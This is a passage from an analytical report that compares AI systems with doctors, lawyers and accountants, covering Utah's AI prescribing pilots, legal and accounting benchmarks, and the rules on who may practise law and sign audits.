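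Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. The two systems' tasks are too different to compare this figure with Doctronic's 91 per cent. A system choosing from a few treatments for one mild condition will often match a physician by chance, particularly if most patients get the same cream.

Utah seems to have learnt from its first pilot. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla's parent company forbids terms of service that limit liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. The agreement also provides for state-vetted outside auditors to validate the company's statistics.

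### More pilots, and the federal question

Utah is expanding the programme before Doctronic's pilot has produced evidence from unsupervised use. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. August AI will handle routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had started by early October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the three newest pilots could all eventually run without human review. The state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, KPCW, 2026). Hospitals could supply outside reviewers and patients' full records, both of which the Doctronic pilot lacks.

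None of these agreements can suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and that it is unclear whether an AI tool is allowed to prescribe at all. Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that could change.

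A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that federal law still limited prescribing to licensed professionals. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Under the bill, Doctronic would need the FDA's permission as well as Utah's.

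## Legal work judged against lawyers, and who may practise law

Researchers tested AI systems on lawyers' exams before anyone compared them with lawyers at work. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the US bar exam in 2023, as Katz, Bommarito and colleagues reported in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. Later models are far stronger, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

Bar exam questions supply the relevant facts, the examiners already know what a good answer contains, and the other candidates are mostly graduates who have yet to practise. The exam therefore doesn't compare a candidate's work with that of practising lawyers. It can be this narrow because a person who passes can almost certainly question a client, keep a secret and recognise when a matter is beyond her ability, whereas a machine may pass without being able to do any of those things.

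### Everyday legal tasks

In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven kinds of task. Eight law firms supplied the questions. An outsourcing company recruited lawyers of average ability, who had two weeks to answer and believed they were working for an ordinary client.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% |
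| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting clauses and data | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The right-hand column overstates how well AI would perform for a law firm, because it shows the best score among four tools and a firm that buys one tool won't get the best score on every task. Vendors could also withdraw a tool from any task before publication. Harvey, whose tool has most of the top scores, withdrew from the EDGAR research task, which left one competitor. The four-point lead on extraction is within the margin of error.

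Some of the mistakes would be easy to miss. One task was to find all the text disclaiming warranties, which appeared in three clauses. Every tool found at least one of them, but none found all three. A lawyer given two clauses might not think to look for a third.

Vals AI used an AI judge to score the answers because marking everything by hand would have taken more than 400 hours. The judge checked each answer against a list of points, one at a time. This is probably more reliable than having it mark whole essays, since the AI judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* missed legal weaknesses even when it was given the correct analysis. However, an answer gets no credit for a good point that isn't on the list.

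The human standard can be low. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) describes a contract-drafting comparison in which experienced lawyers produced a reliable first draft in only 56.7 per cent of tasks. Some of the AI tools matched or beat them. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the lawyers spent nearly 13 minutes on each task, while the tools took seconds. A client paying for a contract would usually expect a lawyer to spend longer and to review the draft.

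The same researchers surveyed 72 lawyers who use AI, and 55 per cent were comfortable with tools that are less than 90 per cent accurate. That tolerance is reasonable if the lawyer reads every draft, but it is weak evidence of what accuracy they would want from a tool that sends contracts out by itself.

### Legal research

In Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published in October 2025, lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 questions about US law without knowing who or what had written them. At least two judges scored each answer, and they could consult a reference answer. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 per cent, and form for 10 per cent. The people who answered the questions for comparison with AI came from a US law firm and could use any research tool except generative AI.

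The lawyers scored 69 per cent overall and the four AI products between 74 and 78. ChatGPT was as accurate as the three specialised legal products, at about 80 per cent, but scored six points lower on sources. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, which Vals AI attributes to questions that needed context, judgement or a comparison of several states' laws.

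Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, and that the average margin was 31 points when AI won and 9 points when the lawyers won. The overall scores are safer to quote, because these figures can't all have been calculated on the same basis as those scores. Together, the figures would put AI about 21 points ahead (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but its lead in the overall scores was between 5 and 9 points.

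The lawyers may have scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which sometimes left out points the reference answer required. They had fewer scores of zero than the AI products, and a busy client might have preferred their shorter answers.

The study tested escalation only by accident, when one question told participants to look in the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed the error and answered under the correct law. Vals AI then dropped the question because the error was unintentional. Tests of whether a system can work alone should include such errors deliberately.

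The scoring may even have discouraged escalation. ChatGPT said eight times that it couldn't find the documents it needed, but it often answered from memory anyway and received partial marks. A lawyer checking such an answer might find it helpful, but a client acting on it alone would be safer if the system stopped and found her a lawyer.

Vendors could again withdraw before the results were published. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, so the published range may leave out a weaker product. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* says that most of the questions seem to have been direct, with a single answer that a person could find in under an hour.

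### Professors who preferred the machine

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used a preference test instead of a list of points. Sixteen US professors of contract law prepared 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, and wrote short answers to some of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that could consult the course textbook, also answered the questions. The professors made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student.

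The professors chose the AI answer over a colleague's 75 per cent of the time. They flagged 3.5 per cent of AI answers as harmful to learning, against 12 per cent of the professors' answers. AI won by similar margins on simple recall and on hypothetical cases, where a student has to apply the law to new facts. Longer answers tended to win, but length and style explained only part of AI's lead.

Blinding was essential here, because lawyers mark work down when they are told AI wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents labelled as human work as more correct than those labelled as AI work. They generally preferred the longer of two acknowledgements of debt, but scored it below the shorter one when the longer was labelled as AI work and the shorter as human work.

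The professors' results varied widely around these averages. The least successful professor won 3 per cent of comparisons against AI, and the most successful won 51 per cent. Judges flagged one professor's answers as harmful about 40 per cent of the time and another's only 1 per cent. So the AI systems were about as good as the best professor in the group, and much better than most. The group may not be typical, since only 16 of the 60 professors who had recently taught from the textbook took part.

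Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than their shared preference for AI answers would explain. The evidence for this seems uneven. If two professors each picked the AI answer three-quarters of the time but judged independently, they would agree in about 63 per cent of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). The professors actually agreed about 77 per cent of the time on policy questions, but only about 65 per cent of the time on hypothetical cases, which are the closest thing in the study to advising a client.

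### A war crimes appeal

Other researchers have tested AI on deciding cases, starting from an experiment in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). In that experiment, 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, with some details changed. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether he could be convicted without having directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported conviction, and others received one that supported reversal. The general was described either as remorseful and having worked for reconciliation, or as unrepentant and mocking the tribunal.

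The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges, though none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o 25 times in each of its four versions. They also compared it with 91 law students who had decided the same case. These are the approximate shares who upheld the conviction when the precedent supported it:

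| Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |

GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent whoever the defendant was. The judges' figures are less certain because only about eight judges saw each version. The tasks also differed a little, because the trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o and it worked from a summary it had written itself.

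Posner and Saran then prompted GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, explaining that it influences real judges. Its response mentioned the general's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

US judges rarely handle war crimes, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the exercise with an ordinary car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger was badly hurt while her friend was driving, and her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

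The experimenters told some judges to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. They told the others to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both friends lived, which was never the state where the accident happened.

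| Decision-maker | Followed the law | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No departures |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Followed the rule more often than the standard |
| Federal judges | 52% | Tended to avoid the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always right in South Dakota, always wrong in Wyoming |

This time sympathy for either side made no clear difference to the judges' decisions. But they applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest the judges thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman without full compensation.

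GPT-4.1's score is almost the same as the judges', but the percentages don't show how the errors were distributed. The judges' departures were scattered, so a litigant could hope for a different judge on appeal, while GPT-4.1 would have decided every Wyoming case wrongly in the same way. GPT-5's perfect record is limited evidence too, because its 200 runs came from one very consistent model answering the same eight questions 25 times each. They don't show how it would handle other questions.

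### Which of them failed?

The judges failed both tests if the standard is the written law, but GPT-5 failed if the standard is how experienced judges decide. Legal scholars have argued over this choice for a century. Formalists want judges to apply the rules whatever the result, while realists think judges do, and sometimes should, consider whether the result is just. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner raised the realist worry in April 2026 when he asked an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

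The judges are easiest to defend in the accident case. South Dakota's standard lists several factors and leaves room for judgement, so Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who applied the law of the accident's location was necessarily wrong. The judges also anticipated a change in the law. In 2019, about a year after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional, which a court that only applied existing rules would not have done.

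That defence doesn't apply to the Wyoming case, where the rule left judges almost no discretion. They still departed from it about 23 per cent of the time, averaged over the four versions of the case. The defence is even weaker for the war crimes appeal. The precedent wasn't binding, so a judge could properly reject it, but a general's remorse after the war is poor evidence of what he intended during it. Judges who depart from a rule for the sake of justice should at least say so, but these judges left the general's character out of their reasons, so nobody could have challenged its influence on appeal.

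So GPT-5's behaviour looks better than the judges' in a routine dispute under a clear rule. But where the law requires judgement, a perfect score shows only that the system agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

A lawyer, unlike a judge, needs to predict what a real court will do. The injured passenger's lawyer has to consider that the court may look for a way around the cap. An AI adviser that assumed judges always follow the rules might tell the passenger to settle for too little. GPT-4o was bad at this kind of prediction. When Posner and Saran asked it how 25 federal judges would vote on the war crimes appeal, it said that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, whichever version of the case it was given.

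Agreement with an average judge can also mislead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences and found that every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. A system that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly on this measure, even if the judges as a group were too harsh. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with members of the public on 25 questions about whether someone had behaved reasonably. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but more favourable to governments and corporations. That difference would matter to a tenant suing a corporate landlord, however good the overall agreement.

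### What the scores leave out

Invented citations are the easiest of the remaining problems to check, but a weighted score can still hide them. Under Vals AI's weights, an answer that stated the law correctly but supported it only with imaginary cases could score 60 per cent, nine points below the lawyers' average, if the judges deducted marks only for the sources. A lawyer who filed that answer in court could face sanctions. Vals AI counted more than 370 reported instances worldwide of practitioners' use of AI leading to invented citations or wrong legal analysis in court submissions. Tests therefore need a separate limit on invented citations, as they do for other serious errors.

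Testing whether a system can draw out facts that the client leaves out is harder. In the research study, all participants received the same complete question and could not ask follow-up questions. To score how well a system questions a client, testers would need actors to play clients who withhold facts, much as actors played patients in the AMIE studies.

Legal strategy takes even longer to judge, since a letter that wins an argument may ruin a settlement months later. In *Artificial Reason and Artificial Intelligence*, Spaić and Jovanović (2024) recall a test that Jaap van den Herik proposed in 1991, in which a machine would have to give flawless legal advice for three months. Few lawyers would pass, but watching a system over months is a good idea. Spaić and Jovanović tested GPT-4 on fact-finding, interpreting texts, classifying cases and reaching decisions, and concluded that it could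 produce results "as if it reasons legally". They also point out that much of a lawyer's work, such as negotiating and writing wills, usually doesn't count as legal reasoning.

A test judge cannot tell from an answer whether the system kept the client's information confidential. An auditor has to inspect the service to find out where the software sends that information, who can read it, and whether the same company also advises the client's opponent.

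Finally, good lawyers disagree, which was Volokh's reason for scoring persuasiveness. An interview in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* contrasts scoring a document against a list with asking an expert which of two documents she prefers. Scoring against a list treats one defensible view as the right one, but an expert who states a preference may not explain it. When a legal question is disputed, the client mainly needs to know that, so it would make sense to mark down any answer that presents the question as settled.

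### Who may give legal advice

A system that did well on all of this would still be subject to the rules on unauthorised practice. In most US states, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's particular circumstances. Anyone may publish a guide to eviction law, but telling a tenant that her eviction notice is invalid will usually count as practising law. The rule depends on who gives the advice rather than how good it is, so even an excellent program probably isn't allowed to tell her this.

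Requiring a licence makes sense because a lawyer owes her client confidentiality and loyalty, and can lose her livelihood for breaking those duties. But many tenants can't afford a lawyer, and for them the realistic alternative to an AI system is no advice at all. Eliot's *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020) notes complaints that the boundaries between authorised and unauthorised practice are vague and even self-serving, and proposes a grid that relates both kinds of practice to his levels of autonomy.

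The levels help identify where the legal problem begins. Software that searches cases for a lawyer raises no question of unauthorised practice, because the lawyer gives the advice. The question arises once the software advises a client directly. But a level doesn't measure quality, so a regulator using Eliot's grid would still need a test and a pass mark.

Some jurisdictions exempt legal software from their rules on who may practise law. In Texas, a federal court held in 1999 that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to the illegal practice of law. The state legislature responded within months by exempting software that carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. It is less certain how far that exemption protects a chatbot that discusses one person's case in detail.

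Utah's Supreme Court went further in 2020 with a programme that lets approved companies offer legal services outside the normal rules. The court put software working without a lawyer in the highest risk category. Companies must report data on their services and complaints, and the court's main concern is whether clients get a wrong result, lose rights they could have used or buy services they don't need. These harms are closer to what clients care about than agreement with a lawyer is, although people who never learn that their advice was bad won't complain.

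Consumer law can also require a test. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The final order, made in early 2025, bars it from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without evidence. The order doesn't determine what its software may do.

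England and Wales have a more permissive rule. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. General legal advice isn't among them, so a company without a lawyer's licence can sell a chatbot that gives tenancy advice, whatever the chatbot scores on tests.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The regulator asked how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not suggest case law, where the risk of inventing cases is high, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for what it produces. The regulator therefore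 relied on the system's narrow scope and on accountable solicitors, and did not publish a score the system had to reach.

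## Accounting and office work: finished tasks, bookkeeping and audit sign-off

Many accounting questions have definite answers, while comparable legal questions are open to argument. If a company's books show $41,200 in the bank and the bank statement shows $40,200, somebody has made a mistake, and a panel of experts is not needed to establish that. Agreement tests therefore suit much of bookkeeping. An imitation test would add little, because two bookkeepers who record the same payment correctly write the same entry.

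Other parts of the work have no single right answer. An accountant has to estimate how many customers will never pay and how many years a machine will last, and two careful accountants may choose different figures. *FinBalance* (2026), a test in which models turn invoices and contracts into a company's accounts, fixes the accounting policies in advance so that each set of documents has one correct result. This makes the scoring reliable but removes the choice of policy, which is part of what a client pays a qualified accountant for.

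Auditors also need professional scepticism, which means questioning evidence and allowing that the client may be mistaken or lying. Testers can plant a forged invoice and see whether a system notices it. Doubts about genuine documents are harder to score, because an auditor who asks for more proof and finds nothing wrong may have done the job well.

The obvious check can mislead even when an answer is checkable. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional law firm that had paid outside lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case and recorded the money as an expense when it should have been an asset. A model compared the firm's list of such assets with its main ledger, found zero in both and reported that they agreed, but the $23,500 was missing from both.

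### Exam results

AI models were passing accounting exams by 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 85.1 per cent across four professional exams, including the one for US certified public accountants (CPAs), according to research that Benchek and colleagues cite. Like GPT-4's bar exam result, this score is now dated.

New exam questions can still show whether a model's knowledge is current. *JFinBench* (2026), which uses recent Japanese exams, includes a question about the law in force on 1 April 2026. A model working without tools cited articles by the numbers they had before an amendment that March.

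### Finished work, compared blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* is a preference test on finished office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US economic output, then chose the occupations in each sector that have the highest total earnings and that people do mainly on computers. The resulting 44 occupations include accountants and auditors, lawyers, and registered nurses.

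Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with files to read, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or report. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts gave the same verdict 71 per cent of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

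The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Because ties count towards this score, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 40 per cent and tie 20 per cent, for a score of 60 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a win-or-tie rate, so a buyer should check which one a vendor is quoting.

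Scores have risen quickly since then. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, was already discussing a rate of 70.9 per cent against professionals that December. On a leaderboard run by Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI models, several 2026 models score between 79 and 86 per cent on the original public tasks. These scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's win-or-tie rates, but Mercor also gives the same models' scores on its own extended version:

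| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The order reverses on the extended version. That version may be harder in ways that suit Fable 5, or developers may have tuned some models to tasks that have been public since 2025. Because such tuning is possible, a regulator would be wise to keep its test cases secret.

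Patwardhan and colleagues also chart the results by occupation, but the public set has only five tasks for accountants and auditors. Changing the verdict on one task would move the profession's score by 20 percentage points, so the chart is weak evidence about accountants.

### What a win rate is worth with and without review

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much time a professional saves by trying the model first, reviewing its work and redoing the task if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the time for review, *H* the time a human needs for the whole task and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is

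*M + R + (1 − w) × H.*

On the public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took four or five minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, so the expected time using the model was about 360 minutes. The saving is small because review takes so long. With these figures, a model has to win about 28 per cent of the time to save any time, so GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent, would have slowed the professional down.

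Skipping the review would save far more, so a company might be tempted to let the model work alone. But experts who graded the tasks GPT-5 lost called roughly 3 per cent of its failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures occurred in at most about two tasks in a hundred. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their time formula leaves out the damage such mistakes can do.

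The tasks also specify exactly what the client wants. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An employee given a vague request would normally ask for clarification, but GPT-5 couldn't.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as GDPval's paper, also tested finished work but had very different results. It used 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers had already done for clients. AI agents received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

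The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. GPT-5 took both tests, which makes the contrast easier to see:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, graphic design, building plans |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Did the judges know which work was human? | They weren't told | Yes, as the reference |
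| GPT-5's score in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap. A model that writes a sound report may still be unable to check whether its drawings of a house are consistent from one angle to the next. Evaluators found that 36 per cent of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues also left out most writing projects because AI could already do many of them, which lowered the score. Labelling the human work may have made the judges harsher on the agents, but even an unbiased judge would reject an eight-second video when the client ordered eight minutes.

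Scores have risen quickly since then. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, lists the new model at 41.3 per cent and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 17.9 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent.

A score of 41.3 per cent means a client would still reject most of the projects, and someone has to check every one to find out which ones are acceptable. The score also doesn't measure performance in accounting, because none of the 23 kinds of freelance work in the final set of projects is accounting or bookkeeping.

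### Closing a company's books every month

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model a fresh start on each task, but a bookkeeper starts each month with the previous month's balances, including any mistakes in them. At the end of the month she "closes the books", which means recording the remaining transactions, comparing the accounts with bank statements and other records, and finalizing the figures.

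Penrose, a New York company, tested AI models on bookkeeping in 2025 with AccountingBench. Using a year of financial records from a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue, Penrose had the models close the books each month and compared their balances with a CPA's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models were typically within 1 per cent of the CPA after the first month. Later, balances were out by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars.

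The models sometimes put a transaction in the wrong category, or recorded it before they had understood the source records, and then had trouble undoing the mistake. As errors built up, the models became confused and stopped trying to correct them, which produced more errors. In a test lasting only one month, they would have seemed nearly ready to work alone.

An invented example shows how a small error can do this. A company earns a true profit of $50,000 a month and repays a loan at $3,400 a month, of which $3,000 reduces the debt and $400 is interest. (In most real loans the split changes slightly each month.) Only the interest is an expense. In January an AI system records the whole payment as an expense, and it copies that entry every month afterward.

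| End of month | Profit so far, in the books | True profit so far | Debt in the books | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $47,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $97,000 |
| June | $282,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $82,000 |
| December | $564,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $64,000 |

The bank balance is correct throughout, because $3,400 did leave the account each month. If the company has 200 transactions a month, the system records 99.5 per cent of them correctly, both in January and over the whole year. A reviewer who ignores monthly differences below $5,000 will never stop the error. By December the books understate profit by $36,000, and at a tax rate of 25 per cent the company would pay $9,000 too little tax.

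The harm comes from repetition. If the monthly $3,000 errors were independent and equally likely to raise or lower profit, many would cancel out, and the total after a year would typically be about $10,000 (3,000 × √12) instead of $36,000. But an AI system that has learnt a wrong rule will apply it every time, and may do so for every client with a loan.

If an agreement test compares only year-end totals, a late correction can earn the system full marks despite its earlier errors. Suppose the system processes the lender's statement in December, reduces the debt by $36,000 and records the difference as income. The year's profit is now right, but December's appears to be $83,000, and an owner who cut staff after reading the June accounts acted on false figures.

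### Results from 2026

Models have become much better at the individual steps. In an earlier test by Digits, which sells accounting software, none of 19 general-purpose models categorised more than 70 per cent of transactions correctly, according to Public Accountant. In a 2026 test by the same company, five leading models beat outsourced accountants at categorising 2,000 transactions. Digits has an interest in how people interpret such tests, but it now argues that any competitor can buy this kind of accuracy.

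Closing the books is still harder. ERP News reported in April 2026 that models in another vendor's test scored above 90 per cent on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but much lower on the month-end close. By August, the best of 42 models reached 84.2 per cent overall, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026).

Benchek and colleagues, who work at Mercor, published a more demanding test in July 2026. Accounting experts wrote 160 month-end tasks set in ten fictional companies, and an AI judge checked each answer against about 14 separate points. Claude Fable 5 met the most, at 56.4 per cent. Each model tried every task eight times:

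| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points met | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks fully correct at least once in eight tries | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully correct in all eight tries | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The last row matters most for unsupervised work, because a company closes its books once and can't pick the best of eight attempts. The researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly, so the scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary month's work. The scores also predate the strongest models of late 2026. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now uses 100 tasks, so its newer scores aren't strictly comparable with these.

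The leading models usually found the right documents but misjudged them. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a report by a charity's own programme director as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A sceptical accountant would have asked for confirmation from the donor.

Each fictional company is shown only at the end of one month, so no model had to work from its own earlier mistakes. The results therefore can't show whether newer models have overcome the drift that Penrose found. Benchek and colleagues also left out tasks that need human input, and they acknowledge that this excludes knowing when to ask, a skill staff accountants use constantly.

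### Ordinary software as the comparator

A human isn't always the right comparison for AI in accounting, because software that follows fixed rules already does some of the work. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) compared AI agents with a conventional rule-based program at finding errors planted in a year of tax filings, invoices and accounts generated for fictional Brazilian companies. The study scored each by estimating what the errors it missed would cost the company in fines and tax, then adding 250 reais for each false alarm.

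For errors that need judgement, such as claiming a tax credit on something ineligible, they estimated the cost of a miss as

*chance of a tax audit × 1.75 × value of the item.*

Missing an item worth 40,000 reais costs 10,500 reais on average if the chance of an audit is 15 per cent, which equals the cost of 42 false alarms, or of 14 if the chance is 5 per cent. Theodoro and Theodoro assumed these probabilities, and choosing one over the other can change which system looks better.

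The best agent did worse than the strongest set of rules. When the scanned documents were clean, the average cost per company was 108 reais with the rules and 5,699 with the agent. When the scans were hard to read, the gap was smaller, with costs of 4,937 and 5,986 reais. In a later experiment, adding an agent to the rules found 9 more real errors but raised 123 more false alarms. A cheaper arrangement used the AI model only to read each page and the rules for the checking.

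Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, and a stronger model might reverse them. Even so, a company that compares an AI system only with its bookkeeper could pay for an autonomous system when a reliable set of rules would have done better.

### What an audit signature certifies

In an audit, an accountant from outside the company examines accounts prepared by its managers. By signing the report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. The auditor must have reasonable assurance of this, a high level of confidence but not certainty. The auditor doesn't certify that every entry is right or that the company is a good investment.

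The signature on an audit report also shows who is answerable. In the UK, a named senior auditor signs on the firm's behalf. In the US, the firm signs the report on a listed company and has to disclose which partner led the audit. Regulators can fine these people or bar them from auditing, and investors may be able to sue. An AI system has no licence that regulators could take away, so even a perfect score on a test of finding errors would not settle who should answer for the errors it misses in real audits.

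Auditors also have to be independent of the people who kept the books. If the same AI model keeps the accounts and audits them, it will probably make the same mistake twice. If it recorded loan repayments as an expense in January, it may not flag them when it audits the accounts in December. An auditor would normally ask the lender to confirm the debt, and the lender's answer would expose the error even if the model had missed it.

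Audit regulators have so far treated AI as a tool that auditors use. In July 2024, staff at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and that the firms still held their employees responsible for the results. Britain's Financial Reporting Council issued its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The council also found that the six largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality, which left them without good evidence for reducing human review.

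Professional bodies have been cautious too. In *Testing Gen AI platforms*, written for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, Pierpoint (2025) wrote that nobody had yet made the case for using chatbots to help identify the risks of material misstatement or to calculate materiality, the size at which an error starts to matter. The rest of an audit depends on these judgements, and a mistake in either could lead the auditor to check the wrong things.

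As of December 2026, no accountancy regulator or professional body is known to have adopted a Turing-style test for AI accountants. A company may not need such a test to be allowed to use AI for ordinary bookkeeping, because neither the US nor the UK requires a professional licence to keep a business's books. Managers can already give this work to an AI system, though they remain responsible for the accounts. A test would mainly help them and the company's lenders and insurers decide whether doing so is sensible.

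### A possible test for an AI bookkeeper

Such a test could combine an agreement test for the entries with a preference test for the estimates, and run for a year of accounts instead of a single task. For small companies, it might look like this:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Domain of operation | US service companies with up to 20 staff and one currency |
| Work | Twelve monthly closes in a row, each starting from the system's own previous balances |
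| Comparators | Two bookkeepers working separately under normal conditions, and a rule-based program |
| Client | A person who knows the business and answers questions, but volunteers nothing |
| Entries | Compared each month with bank, lender and tax records |
| Estimates | Rated by accountants who don't know the source |
| Planted problems | The owner's private spending, a supplier's suspicious change of bank details, a sale in a foreign currency |
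| Pass mark | Non-inferior to the bookkeepers on ordinary errors; no material misstatement in any month; every planted problem escalated |

The second bookkeeper shows how often competent humans disagree. The client tests whether the system asks about a payment it doesn't understand. The foreign sale lies just outside the domain of operation, so the system should hand it to a human even if it could guess the right entry.

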